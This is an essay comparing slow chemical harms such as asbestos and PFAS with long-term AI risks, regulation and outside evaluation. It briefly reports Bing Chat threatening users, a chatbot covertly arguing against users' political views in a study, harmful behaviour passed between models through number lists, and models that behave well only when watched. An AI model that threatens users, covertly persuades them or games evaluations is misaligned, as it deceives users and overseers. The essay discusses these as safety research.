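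Other effects take years of use to appear, such as doctors losing skills they no longer practice or any effects on children of growing up with chatbots as companions. Chatbots have been in mass use only since late 2022, so their record provides little evidence about any effect that takes decades.

But the long latency of asbestos has a known biological cause, and nobody has identified a comparable process for most of the harms people fear from AI. Harm could still appear after a long delay, which is a reason to keep checking, but the absence of harm so far is not evidence that it is coming.

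### Persistence

A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it or switch it off for everyone. Once the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), anyone can keep a copy, and the company cannot recall every copy. The copies do not decay, so in that narrow sense released weights are more persistent than any PFAS.

However, a stored model does nothing until somebody runs it, whereas PCBs in a whale's blubber keep acting on the whale. Most people stop using old models when better ones come out. The useful measure of persistence is therefore how long people keep using a model, which for most models has been no more than a few years. Malicious users are the exception, because they may want an old model with weak safeguards.

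Dependence may last longer than any one model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored it within days and kept it in ChatGPT until the following February. Businesses can become dependent too. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives warned that American companies were building on Chinese models with downloadable weights, and that removing these later would take years (The Record, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). The chairs wanted to restrict those models, so they had a reason to stress the difficulty, but the long use of older software supports their warning. Banks still process trillions of dollars with programs in COBOL, a language from the 1960s.

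The objection that people can change software faster than they can recover a pollutant holds for the software itself, but less well for everything that comes to rely on it. A patch can reach a billion users overnight, but it cannot restore a skill that a profession has stopped teaching or rehire the people who used to do the work. Even so, undoing a mistake with AI would usually be easier than getting PFAS out of groundwater, because a society could at least stop the exposure.

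### Tracing the cause

Suppose a hiring system lowers some applicants' chance of an interview from 10 percent to 9 percent. Someone who applies for 50 jobs will get 4.5 interviews on average instead of 5, and no single rejection will look suspicious. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need about 13,500 applications from each group. A small excess of cancers is hard to detect for the same reason.

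When harm comes directly from an AI system's decisions, individual causes can be much easier to trace than they were for chemicals, provided that someone kept the records and will share them. A researcher with access to an AI hiring system can submit the same application twice, changing only the suspected detail, and see whether the score changes. No comparable test can show whether a particular patient would have fallen ill without exposure to asbestos.

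The advantage disappears when the harm works through how people think and act. If trust in the news declines over ten years, researchers cannot rerun the decade without chatbots. Social media already presents this problem. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are generally skeptical of catastrophic AI risk, concede in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that attributing harm to social media is extremely hard, that the research remains contested, and that regulators have been slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transportation, where failures are easy to attribute, and others to resemble social media.

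### Evidence held by the makers

AI resembles PFAS most closely in who holds the evidence. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, much as chemists could test blood for PFOS, but they need a company's permission to test a model it uses only internally or to see how the company trained that model.

The clearest early example is Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025).

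AI companies have since given outsiders more access than DuPont or 3M did. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organizations. The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

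The results so far are mixed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, a kind of correction that no outsider was in a position to make to DuPont in 1984.

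But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up too. That may well be true, but the redaction means that readers cannot check METR's reasoning on a central question and have to trust its judgment.

The comparison with C8 still favors the AI companies. Readers of METR's assessment know that something is missing, and people outside the company have seen what it is, whereas the residents of Lubeck, West Virginia, did not know there was anything to ask about. But the new arrangements depend on agreements with the companies. A company under financial pressure might narrow outsiders' access when the findings could cost it money, which is when the public would need that access most.

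### Replacement by successors

DuPont took years to replace PFOA with GenX, while AI companies replace their models every few months. Like GenX, each new model starts with less evidence against it than the one it replaces, and a long record of safe use may be weak evidence that the next version is safe. "Elicitation" points out that even minor changes can alter how safe a model is.

Faults can also pass from one model to the next. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although the lists contained no reference to them. The same method transmitted harmful behavior. The transfer happened only when both models started from the same base model, but companies often build new models that way.

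Replacement AI models are much quicker to test than replacement chemicals. A laboratory can run every old test on a new model within days, while toxicologists needed years of animal studies to compare GenX with PFOA. This makes regrettable substitution easier to catch in AI, as long as the tests cover the right faults. Tests designed around DDT were poor at detecting PFOA, and tests designed around today's models may miss faults in later ones.

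### Two accounts of a slow catastrophe

Most arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, involve a powerful system that seizes control fairly suddenly. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this "decisive" risk and contrasts it with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms build up until society can no longer recover from a shock. The causal steps are these:

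1. Different AI systems do limited damage in separate areas, such as news, finance and computer security.
2. The damage spreads through the connections between those areas.
3. The harms make each other worse. Disinformation, for example, lowers the trust that people need in order to respond together to a cyberattack.
4. A shock that society would once have survived sets off a collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the steps with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is everywhere, and people can no longer tell real news from fake. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments that no longer trust one another drift into war.

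A loss of resilience compounds over repeated shocks. Suppose a society faces ten serious shocks in a century and has a 99 percent chance of recovering from each. It will get through all ten about 90 percent of the time. If accumulated damage lowers the chance to 90 percent per shock, it will get through all ten only about 35 percent of the time. Asbestos deaths, by contrast, simply add up, because one person's mesothelioma does not make the next person more likely to fall ill.

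One objection is that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the world is now more connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example. The pandemic disrupted life everywhere within weeks, but economies recovered, so it is also evidence of resilience. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic and calls for monitoring critical thresholds, but doesn't say where they lie. Until someone specifies them, it is hard to say what observation would count against the theory.

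In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a catastrophe that could happen without a final shock. Their premise is that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and about 60 percent of national income goes to labor. Governments depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, which gives citizens some power even under dictators.

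If AI can do the work more cheaply, that dependence weakens. Companies that insist on human decision-makers lose out to those that don't. Governments live off taxes on AI profits, as some oil states live off oil, and have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them. Police forces and armies that run on AI can no longer refuse an order to fire on a crowd. All of this can happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power.

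Kulveit and colleagues think the usual remedies may make matters worse. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would not starve, but they would depend on a state that no longer needs them. Companies could meanwhile use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. In the milder version, people stay rich but lose their say over how society develops, while in the severe one they can no longer afford land, energy or food. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models the severe version as a chain from widespread use of AI, through lost jobs, to people who cannot meet their basic needs. It places most of the possible safeguards late in the chain, in how society adopts AI and supports the people it displaces.

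In the gradual disempowerment account, AI does harm by working well, so better engineering would not remove the problem. PCBs, by contrast, did harm when they leaked, and a perfectly sealed transformer would have been harmless. A record of leaks and toxic by-products is therefore a poor guide to gradual disempowerment.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes both accounts for including only feedback that makes things worse. People who lose their jobs or their vote usually fight back, but both accounts show a society moving toward disaster without serious opposition. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. He also suggests that the fear of advanced AI could cause major upheaval before the technology does.

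The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss resistance and explain why it might fail, though they don't show that it would. The chemical histories provide some evidence for both sides. Public anger after *Silent Spring* helped end most uses of DDT, while asbestos workers had unions and still waited half a century for a ban. But the harm itself didn't take away the victims' power to object in any of those cases. If AI made strikes and protests useless, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, opposition would have to succeed before that happened.

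### Slow effects that researchers have measured

The best evidence of slow harm from AI so far concerns lost skills. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In examinations carried out without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. The finding worries people because missed growths can become cancers years later, so the harm would be a disease with a long latency. But the study was not randomized, and changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop.

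Randomized experiments have found that people can learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete a task with an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50 percent on a test afterward, compared with 67 percent for the rest. Participants who asked the AI for explanations scored higher than those who had it write the code.

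The design of the tool also matters. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students different kinds of help with math. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than students without one, but scored 17 percent worse than them on a later exam where no one had a chatbot. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did even better in practice, and did about as well on the exam as students who had practiced without a chatbot. Changing the chatbot's instructions therefore removed most of the harm, whereas chemists found it very hard to remove the harmful properties of PFAS while keeping the useful ones.

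None of these studies tested whether the skills would come back with practice, so they say nothing about persistence.

Evidence on jobs is divided. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT appeared. Their data rule out an average effect of more than about 2 percent. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed ones. These findings can both be right, since an average over all workers can hide a loss among beginners. Neither study found anything close to the wholesale replacement of labor that Kulveit and colleagues describe,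 and both used data that predate the most capable models.

The most informative null result concerns a common worry that a chatbot could gradually shift its users' politics without their noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Opinions moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

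So small doses of persuasion did not add up to a large effect, at least over eight weeks and on one issue. This seriously weakens the assumption that AI harms accumulate the way PFAS do in blood. The result is less reassuring about elections, because a 1-point shift among a chatbot's users could decide a close one without any voter being able to tell. In this experiment, however, the open argument was the larger danger, and it is also much easier to notice and regulate.

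### Whether to wait for evidence

In 2024 California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science." Casper and colleagues object that such demands can keep the evidence from appearing. Companies disclose selectively, and researchers study what is easy to measure. Most computer science professors at leading universities have taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it exploded on the next one.

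They also compare recent arguments against AI regulation with testimony from 1965 on tobacco and a 1990 paper on climate change, all of which called for better evidence before anyone acted. The resemblance is real, but it doesn't show who is right, because people who want more evidence for honest reasons say the same thing.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, such as releasing a certain model, from process rules, which govern how developers work. Process rules might require developers to register their most advanced models, let outsiders assess the risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the evidence.

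The PFAS lawsuits strengthen this argument. DuPont's internal memos eventually helped its victims in court, and lawyers now advise companies to be careful about putting dangers in writing. Without a duty to document risks, a company might learn from DuPont to keep fewer records. Casper and colleagues propose letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, so that having sparse documentation would count against the developer.

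Critics reply that paperwork is a burden and that process rules lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that large developers have already promised to do much of what these rules require, and that if the new information persuades lawmakers to go further, the system is working. They are less convincing when they call the downside of requiring some companies to file unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", because the burden might be significant for a small company.

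In February 2025 Casper and colleagues counted 15 such measures and found that the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one. American states have since acted quickly. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The US government had no comparable power over most chemicals until decades after companies began selling them.

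Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about the danger because they expect AI to change society slowly. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI, so there are many opportunities to step in after a company has developed a model. They prefer resilience to restrictions on who may build powerful models, because they think such restrictions would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

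Slow adoption helps only if the harm shows up faster than use grows. Asbestos spread over a century, which should have been enough time to adapt, but the diseases it caused took decades to appear, so the danger of current conditions stayed hidden. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach should work well for faults that appear in days, but for effects that take a generation, slow adoption could mean a longer wait before anyone knows about them.

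They have partly anticipated this. The guide says they should have been clearer that resilience also matters for diffuse risks, and it acknowledges that the harm flattering chatbots did to some people surprised most observers. They also want governments to monitor how people use AI, require reports of failures and protect whistleblowers. They and Casper's group therefore largely agree on process rules. Their main disagreement is over whether governments should restrict powerful models before anyone has observed the harm.

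Narayanan and Kapoor's position also counts against the clean-record argument. They hold that there is no useful reference class for AI risk, so estimates of its probability have no sound basis. If they are right, neither the good record of electricity and the internet nor the bad record of asbestos can show whether the risk is low or high. They use earlier technologies mainly to predict how fast AI will spread, which is a more modest inference. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, challenges even that, arguing that gradual effects do not make AI continuous with past inventions. According to the legal review Jotwell, the case against drastic intervention also does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

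### Why chemicals say little about AI takeover

Chemicals such as DDT have no goals, cannot copy themselves and do not change their behavior when tested. Once governments stopped the sources, the remaining problem was large and expensive, but the chemicals could not resist efforts to control them. A sudden takeover by an AI system would depend on the abilities that chemicals lack.

Humanity's survival of asbestos and PFAS is no reassurance about an AI system that can plan, because neither case required people to contain such a system. The long delays before governments restricted these chemicals are also not evidence that an AI takeover is more likely. Arguments for and against that risk have to be based on how AI systems behave.

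Narayanan and Kapoor argue this way. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, speculative, meaning that its true probability might be zero. They argue that a system that followed its instructions far too literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone gave it an important one. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem and note that developers can examine a model's internal workings. The argument is weakest for a system that behaves well in minor jobs because it detects that people are watching. Developers cannot yet read a model's workings reliably enough to rule out this behavior.

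The part of the chemical record that does carry over to AI is how people responded to warnings. DuPont and the asbestos companies kept selling products after they had evidence of harm, and regulators let them, even though the substances had no ability to hide the danger. Developers of an AI system that could conceal its faults would need to be more willing to act on ambiguous warnings than those companies were.
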